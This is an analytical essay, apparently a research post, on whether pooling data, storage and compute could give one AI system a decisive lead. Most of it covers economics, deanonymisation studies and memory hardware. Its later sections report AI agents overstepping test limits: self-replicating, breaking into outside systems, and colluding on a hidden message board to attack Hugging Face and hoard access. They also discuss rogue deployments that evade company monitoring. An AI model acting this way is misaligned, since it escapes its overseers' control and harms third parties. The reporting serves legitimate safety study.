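In his Khaleej Times essay *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu says Hayek's argument implies that even an all-powerful language model could not handle dispersed knowledge. But Hayek's point was about statistics, and an AI system can read one manager's message, or look at a photograph of one half-empty shelf, without first reducing it to a number.

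Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI makes central control more efficient in two ways. It turns local and tacit knowledge into data that a headquarters can collect, and it lets the headquarters process far more of that data. They describe a company with N local managers whose headquarters can handle information from only K of them. Central ownership is certain to be more efficient if

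λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

λ (lambda) is the factor by which coordination from the centre raises the value of a manager's effort, such as the effort of learning what local customers like. α (alpha) is the share of that value the manager could produce without the headquarters.

In a chain of 100 cafés where α is 0.1, suppose the headquarters can process information from only 20 cafés. Central ownership is then sure to be better only if coordination makes managers' efforts at least 5.5 times as valuable. If AI lets the headquarters process information from all 100, a factor of 1.1 is enough. But this formula applies only if the managers' knowledge can be transferred. If it can't, local ownership is better in the same model, because managers who own their cafés have more reason to study the neighbourhood.

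Some companies centralised such decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to instruct each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. In 1987 Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite, so that managers there could see what every store was selling. Hayek would probably have classed much of this information as local knowledge, but cash registers and computers made it available to headquarters.

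Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list limits. AI systems still do worse in rare situations with little past data and on unusual personal tastes, although they may improve at both. Network delays can favour local decisions, and laws on privacy or professional licensing may keep decisions local.

Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge can also flow outwards. He says the headquarters of a franchise often holds the tacit knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains, while its local branches follow a manual. With a good AI system, a restaurant owner could forecast demand as well as a large chain and might no longer need the chain. Which effect is stronger may depend on how many people can use the best AI.

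The retail examples show that one company can run its own shops from the centre, but not that a system holding everybody's data could run everybody's affairs. Such a system would need a continuous supply of new data, since a copy of every shop's stock list would be out of date within hours. People who disliked being managed from afar could stop supplying accurate information.

### What one retailer gained from more data

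Amazon's sales forecasts offer a rare measure of what more data is worth to a company. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the forecasts became more accurate when Amazon sold more products in a category and when it had a longer sales history for each product.

In the version they published in 2019, they explain that errors should in theory shrink in proportion to

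1/√N + 1/√T

where N is the number of products and T is the length of the history. Quadrupling either one would halve its part of the error. In practice, longer histories did improve the forecasts, by less and less as they grew, but more products made almost no difference in most categories. Forecasts also improved over time in a way that neither kind of data explained, which Bajari and colleagues think may be due to better models and technology.

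A company can quickly get data on more products by buying a competitor or its records, but it has to wait for a new product's sales history to build up, although a competitor that already sells the product may have some. Adding more databases might therefore improve forecasts less than their size suggests. But the study covers only one company and one kind of forecast. A retailer might gain more from a different type of information, such as its suppliers' delivery problems, than from more sales records.

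### What joining datasets reveals about people

Data about people can become much more revealing when somebody combines it. Suppose a clinic releases a file for medical research without patients' names, and a running club publishes its members' details:

| | Area | Date of birth | Sex | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's file | North | 14 March 1971 | Female | Treated for epilepsy |
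| Club's list | North | 14 March 1971 | Female | Anna Berg |

The clinic's file contains no names and the club's list contains no health information, but together they suggest that Anna Berg has epilepsy. The inference is reliable only if no other woman in the area shares her date of birth.

That is likely even in quite a large area. If residents are up to 80 years old, there are about 365 × 80 = 29,200 possible dates of birth, and 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. Suppose 10,000 people live in the area and are spread evenly over these combinations. The chance that none of the other 9,999 shares a given resident's combination is

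(1 − 1/58,400)^9,999 ≈ 0.84

About 84% of the residents are therefore unique. The real figure for the United States is similar. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that postcode, date of birth and sex single out 87% of the population. Another study it cites found that four records of where a person was and when were enough to identify 95% of people in mobile phone data.

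Identification works so well because each independent fact divides the number of candidates. Suppose that in a city of a million people, one resident in 1,000 works for a particular employer and one in 1,000 belongs to a particular gym. Either fact alone leaves 1,000 candidates, but both together leave about one. Further matching facts are then unnecessary for identification, but every additional dataset can still reveal something new about the person. The same reasoning applies to organisations. A factory's electricity use, deliveries and job advertisements might together reveal an expansion that none of them would prove alone.

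#### Identification by language models

The clinic and the club store their information in matching columns. Older methods needed data like this or a skilled investigator, and that requirement protected most people who wrote under false names. Language models can now find the same kinds of clues in ordinary writing.

Lermen and colleagues tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site, who had linked their accounts to their professional profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web search to work out who the users were. It correctly identified 226 of them, or 67%, and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

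In a larger test, the researchers started from 987 professional profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000. They set the system to answer only when it was confident enough for 99% of its answers to be right. It found 45.1% of the matches, compared with 0.1% for an adapted version of an older method. When only 90% of its answers had to be right, it found 68.3% of the matches among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000, so a much larger pool of candidates protected people only slightly more.

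The amount people wrote mattered more. Lermen and colleagues also tried to match the accounts of film fans on Reddit, another discussion site, using only their opinions about films. The system matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, again with 90% of its answers correct.

These success rates would probably be lower for the general public, since people who link an account to their real name are not trying hard to hide. Tests on people who had been promised some privacy are smaller. In December 2025 Anthropic released interviews with 125 scientists after removing some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked six out of 24 of these interviews to particular scientific works. Lermen and colleagues believe their agent correctly identified nine out of 33 scientists, but they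 had to judge the matches themselves.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, created 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people, so they knew the correct identity for each one. Models with public weights identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web. Hiding names and other specific terms gave little protection. In a sample of the interviews, at least one system still found the right person 85.3% of the time.

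Agents may identify people even when nobody has asked them to. In an experiment in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Claude 4.5 correctly identified the person in 16 out of 20 cases while doing a task with a harmless purpose. GPT-5 succeeded in 19 out of 20 when asked directly to identify people.

Of the three uses of data, learning about people seems to gain the most from unrestricted access. A system that could also search phone records and private messages would identify far more people than these agents did and learn more about each one. But if it named a million people and 90% of its answers were right, it would still name the wrong person 100,000 times. Many of its competitors could also do some of the same things, since the researchers used commercially available models and public information.

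### What nobody has recorded

Access to every database would not provide facts that nobody has written down or measured. A government may not have decided how it will respond to a crisis, and a customer may not know how much they would value a product that doesn't exist yet. A model can make predictions about both, but no database contains the answers.

Existing records can also mislead people about causes. If patients who took a certain drug died more often than others, the drug may be dangerous, or doctors may have given it mainly to the sickest patients. With more records of the same kind, researchers could estimate the difference in death rates more precisely, but they still wouldn't know which explanation was right. They can sometimes correct for how ill the patients were, if somebody recorded it. Otherwise they need an experiment that assigns the drug at random.

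Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI models will eventually have to learn from observation and real-world experiments to surpass human knowledge about the real world. Such experiments often can't go faster than the process they study. Suppose a trial needs a year to recruit patients and two years to follow them. Access to every hospital's records might cut recruitment to a tenth of a year, but the trial would still take 2.1 years. The records could also help researchers choose a more promising drug to test and so avoid some failed trials, but researchers would still have to wait two years to see the drug's effects after two years.

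## What more storage would add

Storing all this data takes less hardware than the claim about linking suggests. At about four bytes per token, the 300 trillion tokens of useful public text take up 1.2 petabytes (1,200 terabytes), which fits on 40 large drives. The whole web, with some 3,100 trillion tokens, would need about 410 drives. Getting data to a processor fast enough to use it is harder than storing it.

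### From fast memory to distant disks

A computer keeps data at several levels of storage, and the faster levels generally hold less. AI chips have *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. The rest of the computer uses ordinary DRAM as its working memory. Flash drives and hard disks are slower but keep their contents when the power is off.

| Level | Capacity of one unit | Bandwidth | Delay | Price per gigabyte | Time to read 140 gigabytes |
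|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM on Nvidia's Rubin chip | 288 GB | 20,000 GB/s | up to 100 nanoseconds | $24–44 (2027 forecast) | 0.007 seconds |
| DRAM module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | up to 100 nanoseconds | $51 | 2.7 seconds |
| Flash drive | 30,000 GB | 7 GB/s | 13 microseconds | $0.20–0.90 | 20 seconds |
| Hard disk | 30,000 GB | about 0.3 GB/s | several milliseconds | $0.04 | 8 minutes |
| Remote machine, 10-gigabit link | no fixed limit | 1.25 GB/s | 79 milliseconds across the Atlantic | varies | 2 minutes |

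The DRAM speeds and the delays for both kinds of memory are rough figures from *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). The flash speeds come from *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026). *A CXL Memory Rack for Multi-Turn LLM Serving* (Jang, Song and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of 15.36 terabytes at about $782,000 in DRAM and $3,000 to $13,600 in flash. The hard disk price is calculated from the $22,600 price of a 30-terabyte flash drive in Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* and the ratio in that title.

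The HBM price is a forecast from the market research firm TrendForce, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). HBM probably isn't actually cheaper than DRAM, since the forecast seems to cover chips bought in bulk, while the DRAM price is for finished modules.

The last column shows why storing data is different from being able to use it. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, and a chip writing text for one user has to read all of it for every token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that each read takes 70 milliseconds on a chip that reads 2,000 gigabytes a second, while the arithmetic takes half a millisecond. If the weights stayed on a single flash drive, a 1,000-token answer would take more than five hours.

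Faster processors don't help with this. According to Ma and Patterson, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, but their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

### Moving an exabyte

A linked system would take 8 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 25 years, to copy one exabyte (a million terabytes, or 8 × 10¹⁸ bits) over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Over a link like the one imagined for the 23 data centres, which carries 6 petabits a second, it would take about 22 minutes.

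But the drives may not keep up with the faster link. An exabyte fills about 33,000 flash drives of 30 terabytes each. Even reading them all at once, at 7 gigabytes a second each, would take 71 minutes. Hard disks would take more than a day. With only the 10-gigabit connection, moving the drives by lorry would be much faster than sending the data.

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 can together read 70 million terabytes a second from their own memory, about 300,000 times the traffic of the global internet. But each chip reads only its own memory at full speed, so linking distant chips over the internet increases the total memory without giving any chip fast access to the rest.

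The system would then have to process what it had copied. If the exabyte were all text, it would contain about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ tokens. A model with 8 billion weights needs roughly two operations per weight to read each token, so reading it all once would take 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the computation used to train Grok 4.

### Information in the weights

A model can use stored information in three ways, the most compact of which is to learn it during training. But a model's weights can't hold all the text it trains on. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, even a perfect predictor has a loss of 1.82 per token. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to 2.6 bits, the least space an average token can take up after compression. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens would therefore fill at least about 460 gigabytes, but its 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, take up 140 gigabytes.

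A model needs more weights to hold more knowledge in them, and the weights have to be in fast memory while it runs. Adding disks alone therefore doesn't increase how much knowledge the weights can hold. A developer also can't simply add a file to the weights or delete one, because changing what they contain takes further training.

### Information in the text before the model

A model can also use information in its *context*, the text available to it when it writes. This works immediately, but the KV cache takes up far more space than the text.

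For Llama 3.1-8B, a Meta model with 32 layers, the same calculation as for Qwen3-8B gives 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 65,536 numbers per token. At two bytes each, they take up 131 kilobytes, which agrees with the 16 megabytes per 128 tokens that Jang and colleagues report.

| Length of text | Size of the text | Size of the KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 16 kilobytes | 0.5 gigabytes |
| 128,000 tokens (the model's limit) | 0.5 megabytes | 17 gigabytes |
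| 1 million tokens | 4 megabytes | 131 gigabytes |

The model's weights are 16 gigabytes, so at its limit the cache is larger than the model. A million-token cache of this kind wouldn't fit in an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Batching users' requests doesn't solve the problem, because users with different texts need different caches. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* estimates that an H100 running a compressed 70-billion-weight model has room for about 30 conversations of 4,000 tokens. One conversation of 120,000 tokens would fill the same space.

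Agents make this worse because they work through long tasks in many steps. Jang and colleagues cite records of agents whose contexts grew to a million tokens, with more than 95% of the tokens reused from one step to the next. Between steps, the operator can either save the cache or delete it and recompute it later.

Saving the cache becomes more worthwhile as the text gets longer. The cache grows in proportion to the text, but much of the computation needed to produce it grows with the square of the length, because the model compares every token with all the earlier ones. For Llama 3.1-8B and 128,000 tokens, an H100 at full speed would need at least six seconds to compute the cache, while loading it from a flash drive takes two and a half seconds. If the model accepted a million tokens, computing the cache would take more than four and a half minutes and loading it would take 19 seconds.

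Extra flash can therefore replace some computing power. Nvidia has designed a storage system that gives each group of chips petabytes of flash for this purpose, and advertises up to five times as many tokens per second as with traditional storage. Jang and colleagues, most of whom work for the memory maker SK Hynix, tested a system that combined flash with DRAM. It performed about 30% worse than a system with a terabyte of DRAM but used a sixteenth as much DRAM.

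### Information in an external store

A large amount of information is cheapest to store outside the model. In *retrieval*, a program divides documents into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It turns a question into numbers the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and puts their text in the model's context. The store can be huge because the model reads only a few passages at a time.

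In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024), an early test at very large scale, Shao and colleagues built a store of 1.4 trillion tokens. Retrieval from it helped models predict text and do knowledge-heavy tasks. But *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) points out that the study compared big stores with big models mainly by training computation. A comparison of the resources each uses over its lifetime would also have to count indexing, storage, searching and the extra text the model has to read.

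The index can be larger than the documents it covers. A store of 1.4 trillion tokens takes up 5.6 terabytes as text, and its index takes up 8.4 terabytes if each 256-token passage is represented by 768 two-byte numbers. Keeping the index in DRAM would cost about $430,000 at Jang and colleagues' prices.

A smaller store can work better than a larger one. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) describes a store built from heavily filtered web pages and a few other sources. That store beat the one built by Shao and colleagues on MMLU, the test of academic and professional questions, while using 4% as much DRAM. Among individual sources, educational and expert material helped most.

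#### Why larger stores can give worse answers

A bigger store is more likely to contain the answer, but it also contains more passages that merely resemble it. Suppose exactly one passage answers a question, each of the others has a one in ten million chance of looking like a better match, and the model reads the top ten. These figures are invented, but they show how suddenly a search can fail:

| Passages in the store | Wrong passages ranked higher, on average | Chance that the model sees the right one |
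|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | almost 100% |
| 50 million | 5 | 97% |
| 100 million | 10 | 46% |
| 200 million | 20 | 0.5% |

Retrieval from real stores declines more gradually because some questions are easier to match than others. Designers can also add a slower, more careful second search or have the model read more passages.

*MEMONDEMAND* (2026) describes a system that searches company documents in several stages and loads only the evidence it needs. The system improved on the best published one by 14.5% with 10 million tokens of documents, but by only two points with all 618 million. When its developers added 522 million tokens of artificial records, its share of correct answers fell to 71%. These records were based on the same projects as the real documents, so the two may have been unusually easy to confuse.

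Even this enlarged collection was about 1,200 times smaller than the store Shao and colleagues built. The results probably differ because the questions were different. Thousands of web pages explain photosynthesis, and any of them could answer a question about it, but only one email may record why a company cancelled an order. An agent's long-term memory is more like the company's files, since much of what it needs to remember will have happened only once. If a linked system kept every message from every agent, its records could become increasingly hard to search.

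### Which memory is scarce

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was the scarcest kind of memory in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that four AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the HBM supply by value, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor production. HBM and the packaging that joins it to processors therefore limited how many AI chips the industry could make.

The shortage spread in 2026, and by June supply was tight for virtually every type of memory (Han, 2026, *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26*). HBM needs three to four times as many silicon wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM (TechInsights, 2026, *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking*), so making more of it leaves less capacity for other memory. Hard disks are scarce too. Seagate, a leading manufacturer, has sold most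 of its output through 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027*).

TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites estimates that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year before, although shipments had grown by only about 4%. This implies that the average price rose about 4.5-fold.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) predicts that DRAM and flash will take up 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. TrendForce also expects these companies' total capital spending to grow by half in 2027, which implies that spending on memory will more than double and spending on everything else will fall by about a tenth.

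New memory supply will take years. Three companies make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, and a new factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, by the think tank CSIS. SK Hynix, one of the three, expects the shortage to last through 2030, according to Ganglani (2026) in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. The company told investors that customers want more than twice what it can supply, and that its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029, according to 董 (2026) in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. SK Hynix profits when customers believe memory is scarce, but it has signed long-term contracts for more than half of its output in 2027 and 2028.

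### When storage would be the limit

Raw recordings could fill a linked system's disks, though text almost never would. A billion cameras that each produce 2 megabits a second would generate about 22 exabytes a day. Storing each day's video would take 720,000 hard drives, if suppliers could provide that many, and would cost almost $900 million at $40 million per exabyte. The system would have to discard most of the video or keep only descriptions of it.

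A more likely limit is the fast memory that working agents need. Million-token caches for 10,000 agents would take up 1.3 petabytes, at the size calculated for Llama 3.1-8B. Storing them would cost about $1 million on flash drives or $67 million in DRAM. Agents that are generating text need their caches in HBM. A site with 40,000 Rubin chips has 12 petabytes of HBM, by Nvidia's figures, which is enough for about 90,000 such agents if the model weights took up no space. That is little more than two agents per chip, and larger models often need more memory per token.

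Adding cheap disks would let the system store more paused agents, but not run more at once. Running more would require more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or models that use less of it. Manufacturers build HBM into the same package as the processor, so getting more generally means getting more AI chips.

Ma and Patterson favour High Bandwidth Flash, a new kind of memory that could ease this limit. It would stack flash chips in the same way as HBM, with each stack holding about ten times as much data and sending it just as fast. But flash takes longer to start each read and wears out with frequent rewriting. So it could hold weights and documents that rarely change, which would free HBM for the caches that agents update with every token.

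## How one system could come to hold pooled resources

An AI system can use a lot of computing power without controlling any of it. OpenAI's staff could have cut off the computing power for the 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem at any moment. Pooled resources give a lasting advantage only if the system, or whoever directs it, can keep using them when others object.

The four ways of getting such resources differ in how much they yield and in who can take them back:

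| Route | Possible yield | How usable it is | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company or state assigns its own machines | Millions of H100-equivalents | Very, thanks to fast links and shared software | Existing customers, contracts, politics |
| Owners agree to connect their systems | A lot of data and many tools, but little computing power so far | Only as far as each owner permits | Consent, which owners can withdraw |
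| A system rents capacity | Whatever it can pay for | Very, while the contract lasts | Money, identity checks, scarce chips |
| A system takes capacity without permission | Small in the known cases | Poor on scattered devices, better inside a data centre | Security, detection, shutdown |

### Machines that a company or state already controls

A company can assign the machines it controls to one system without outside permission. These machines are also the easiest to use together, because they sit in large data centres and mostly run the same software. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel says Microsoft alone has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. That is about 25 times the estimated cost of the imagined ring around 23 sites, though Microsoft presumably needs the fibre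 for much more than training.

The main obstacle is that the machines already serve paying customers. Giving them all to one system would cut off the income that pays for the chips, and a company such as Google would have to break contracts to get back the chips it rents out.

A government could override those contracts. Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so the United States is better placed than any other country to force companies to pool them. At the end of 2025, the five companies' combined supply of chips would have been about eight times what OpenAI used. But Google's and Amazon's own chips need different software from Nvidia's, so giving each type of chip separate jobs would be easier than training one model on all of them.

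Building up this much capacity in secret would be hard. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier models, even across several sites. New data centres and the cables between them require large construction projects, which governments can track. Outsiders would find it harder to notice a company giving its existing machines a new task.

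### Links that owners agree to

Two common standards let separately owned systems work together. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects a model to outside tools and data. If a company wants to let agents use its calendar, for example, the process is roughly this:

1. The company runs a program called an MCP server, which lists the actions it offers, such as finding a free hour or booking a meeting.
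2. The agent's software reads this list and passes it to the model.
3. The model writes a request for one of the actions, with details such as the date.
4. The server checks what this user may do, if the company has set it up to do so, then carries out the action and returns the result.

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), released in 2025, connects AI agents to one another. Each agent publishes a description of its skills and of how other agents should identify themselves. Another agent can then send it a task, track the task's progress and collect the result. Neither agent needs access to the other's memory, tools or reasoning.

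Both protocols carry requests and results. They don't merge the two systems' weights, and one side can't run its own programs on the other's chips unless the owner offers that as a service. A travel company's agent might be able to check a hotel's prices and reserve rooms, but this wouldn't let it read the guest list or train a model on the hotel's servers. The hotel could also limit the number of bookings or end the arrangement. An agent linked to 10,000 companies therefore has only limited permission from each, which that company can cancel.

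Some of these permissions are becoming broader. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute sorted more than 1,000 finance-related MCP servers into five levels by how much they let an agent do. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new servers let agents take actions such as transferring assets or trading, instead of only reading and analysing data. The institute looked only at public listings and didn't check whether the servers worked as described.

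Permissions can also combine in ways that no owner intended. An agent allowed to read a company's confidential files and send emails can send those files to a competitor. So although a connection entitles an agent only to what its owner grants, the agent may be able to do more if the owner sets the limits carelessly or the software fails to enforce them.

### Volunteers, miners and household devices

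Owners can also lend computing power itself. The largest volunteer project so far is Folding@home, whose members let their computers simulate proteins for medical research. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time, according to Epoch AI. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it could have done

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

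That is about the scale of GPT-4's training. But by the end of 2025, Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could deliver more than 120 times as much computing power as Folding@home at its peak. Repeating Grok 4's training would have taken Folding@home's volunteers six and a half years, even without the losses that slow connections cause. Protein simulations suit scattered computers better than AI training does, because each computer can work on its own piece for a long time.

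Bitcoin has attracted far more equipment, because it pays the people who run the machines. Epoch AI values the machines and buildings behind the network at about $30 billion. The same money would pay for an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, which could do a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times as large as Grok 4's. An AI project couldn't use the Bitcoin machines, because their chips are built for a single calculation. It would have to persuade investors to buy new machines suited to AI, presumably by paying them as Bitcoin does.

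#### One per cent of the world's devices

It is tempting to think that a system needs only a tiny fraction of the world's household devices to outmatch any data centre. Suppose there are 10 billion devices and a system gets the use of 1% of them, or 100 million. Most are televisions, cameras and other small devices, but one in ten is a computer with a good graphics card. All the figures in this table are invented, except that it counts an H100 as a thousand trillion operations a second:

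| | Small devices | Computers with graphics cards |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 90 million | 10 million |
| Operations per second, each | 0.1 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Total on paper | 9,000 H100-equivalents | 200,000 H100-equivalents |
| Total if available a quarter of the time | 2,250 H100-equivalents | 50,000 H100-equivalents |

Small devices make up 90% of the pool but contribute only 4% of its computing power, so the number of devices is a poor measure of that power. If every device were available all the time, the pool would have about 209,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic's New Carlisle site, one of the largest data centres at the end of 2025, had about 300,000, according to Epoch AI. After allowing for the hours when devices are off or busy, the pool's computing power is about a sixth of New Carlisle's and 0.3% of the total for the world's operating AI chips.

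If the devices were six times as fast, or the system captured 6% of them instead of 1%, the pool would roughly match the data centre in raw operations, and with higher figures it would exceed it. Limits on memory and connections would still prevent the pool from doing the same work.

A model the size of Marin's, with 535 billion weights, takes up 535 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. If each graphics card holds 16 gigabytes, 34 home computers have to share one copy of the model, and every token has to pass through all 34 in turn. At 20 milliseconds per handover, each token takes 0.68 seconds, so a 1,000-token answer takes more than 11 minutes. The group could work on other requests in the meantime, which would raise its total output but not speed up any one answer. It would also lose computers as people switched them off. If each has a 1% chance of being switched off in a given hour, there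 is a 29% chance that the group loses at least one in that hour.

The pool would be much better at running small models. A model with 9 billion weights fits on a single graphics card, so about 2.5 million copies could run at once. They could handle a vast number of simple, separate jobs, such as messaging individual people. They would be much less useful for a problem too hard for one copy, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

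### Renting capacity

A system that rents chips in a data centre avoids these problems because the chips come with enough memory and fast connections, but it is limited by how much money it has. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each H100, $1 million rents about 200 of them for 100 days. Repeating Grok 4's training in that time would take about 190,000 H100s running at 30% of their maximum speed and would cost more than $900 million.

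An AI system can't sign a contract in its own name, so it would need a person or company to act for it, or a false identity. For a large order it would also have to outbid existing customers. Cloud companies collect data on how their clients use computing power and know who is renting large amounts of it, according to Transformer. If governments had these companies share the information, nobody could hide a big project by dividing it among several providers. Reinforcement learning may make monitoring harder, because the training can be spread over many smaller sites.

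Even if a system passes every check to rent computing power, the cloud company can still switch the machines off, and a government can order the company to do so. Renting can therefore support a lead only while the owners of the chips don't see the system as a threat.

### Taking capacity without permission

A system that takes machines without permission might be able to keep them. Researchers have mainly studied this by testing whether models can copy themselves to new machines. AISI uses a set of tests called RepliBench, which covers skills such as passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025.

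The models were best at obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and to keep their access, the steps that matter most for holding resources. The tests are also simplified, and AISI warns that a model could pass them and still fail in the real world, where it would have to complete all the steps in order without anybody noticing.

In 2026, models improved at the later steps. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Palisade Research, 2026) describes an experiment in which models with public weights broke into deliberately vulnerable test servers and installed working copies of themselves. Those copies then did the same to other servers.

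*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study for Anthropic, examines cheaper hardware such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 could complete the whole process, although Anthropic had removed some security steps from the test, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

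They think such a replicator would be hard to stop, because it would have no central point to switch off, but that it would spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling every few days. At three days per doubling, it would take about 80 days to grow from one device to 100 million, assuming an unlimited supply of vulnerable devices and no response from manufacturers or internet providers. To reach that size, it would have to capture almost 300 times as many machines as the largest hijacked network in Sotala's old estimate. By the figures in the table, 100 million small devices would have a total theoretical computing power of about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

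#### The break-ins of 2026

Several models entered real outside systems during security tests in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents across seven test runs. According to the test instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and used a password from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

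The same model tried to find money to pay for a phone number and failed. This failure is a useful check on the test results, where models were best at obtaining money and computing power. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no co-ordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. It then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes similar behaviour in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards. One agent invented several people to persuade a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. An agent also left public messages and accounts for other agents, and some later found and used them. The behaviour lasted about three days, but AISI's staff ended all the runs within an hour of the first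 alert, and their investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

The closest case to the unauthorised pooling in the claim about linking happened at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents that were supposed to work alone in separate tests set up a message board and pooled their work and computing power. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says that METR and the research organisation Redwood Research counted 1,200 agents that exchanged 70,000 messages, and that 700 of those agents joined the attack.

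The agents divided up the work and shared passwords, and some began to collect access that might be useful to the group instead of working on their own tasks. They also got in each other's way. One agent complained that another's programs were blocking its queue and that requests to pause had gone unanswered. The attack didn't improve the agents' test scores, because they were trying to fool a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

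These incidents show that agents can get into well-defended systems and sometimes cooperate without being told to. They are much weaker evidence that an AI system could keep control of large resources. As far as the published accounts show, the models kept running on machines that their developers or testers controlled, so ending the tests also ended the attacks. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, but they lost it once staff found out. However, OpenAI took about a week after the agents broke into Hugging Face to discover what was happening, which would be a long time for a system trying to copy itself elsewhere.

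#### Hiding inside an AI company

An AI company's data centres would be a far better target than household devices. One per cent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 was about 17,000 H100-equivalents, a third of what the imagined pool of 100 million devices could deliver. It also comes with fast connections and enough memory for the largest models.

METR calls a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission a *rogue deployment*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR's researchers access to their most capable internal models for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it very robust. METR (2026) later specified that the agents couldn't hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep one running if the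 company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected hiding such a deployment and keeping it running to become easier in the following months.

A model might try this to complete a task, without seeking power for its own sake. Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that companies train models to pursue a solution by whatever means the models can find, and more computing power is often one of those means. The events at OpenAI fit this explanation, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the 22% of tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved.

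A larger deployment would take more chips from people who are already short of them. At $2 per chip-hour, the use of 17,000 H100-equivalents is worth about $800,000 a day. A system could hide this use for a while by recording the work as ordinary research, but it would have to keep deceiving the staff waiting for those chips and evading the monitoring programs that companies have strengthened since July.

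## When a lead in resources would be decisive

Bostrom's *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead big enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination, whether or not it ever tries. Having more chips than anyone else may make a company richer and its models better, but it doesn't give the company power over others.

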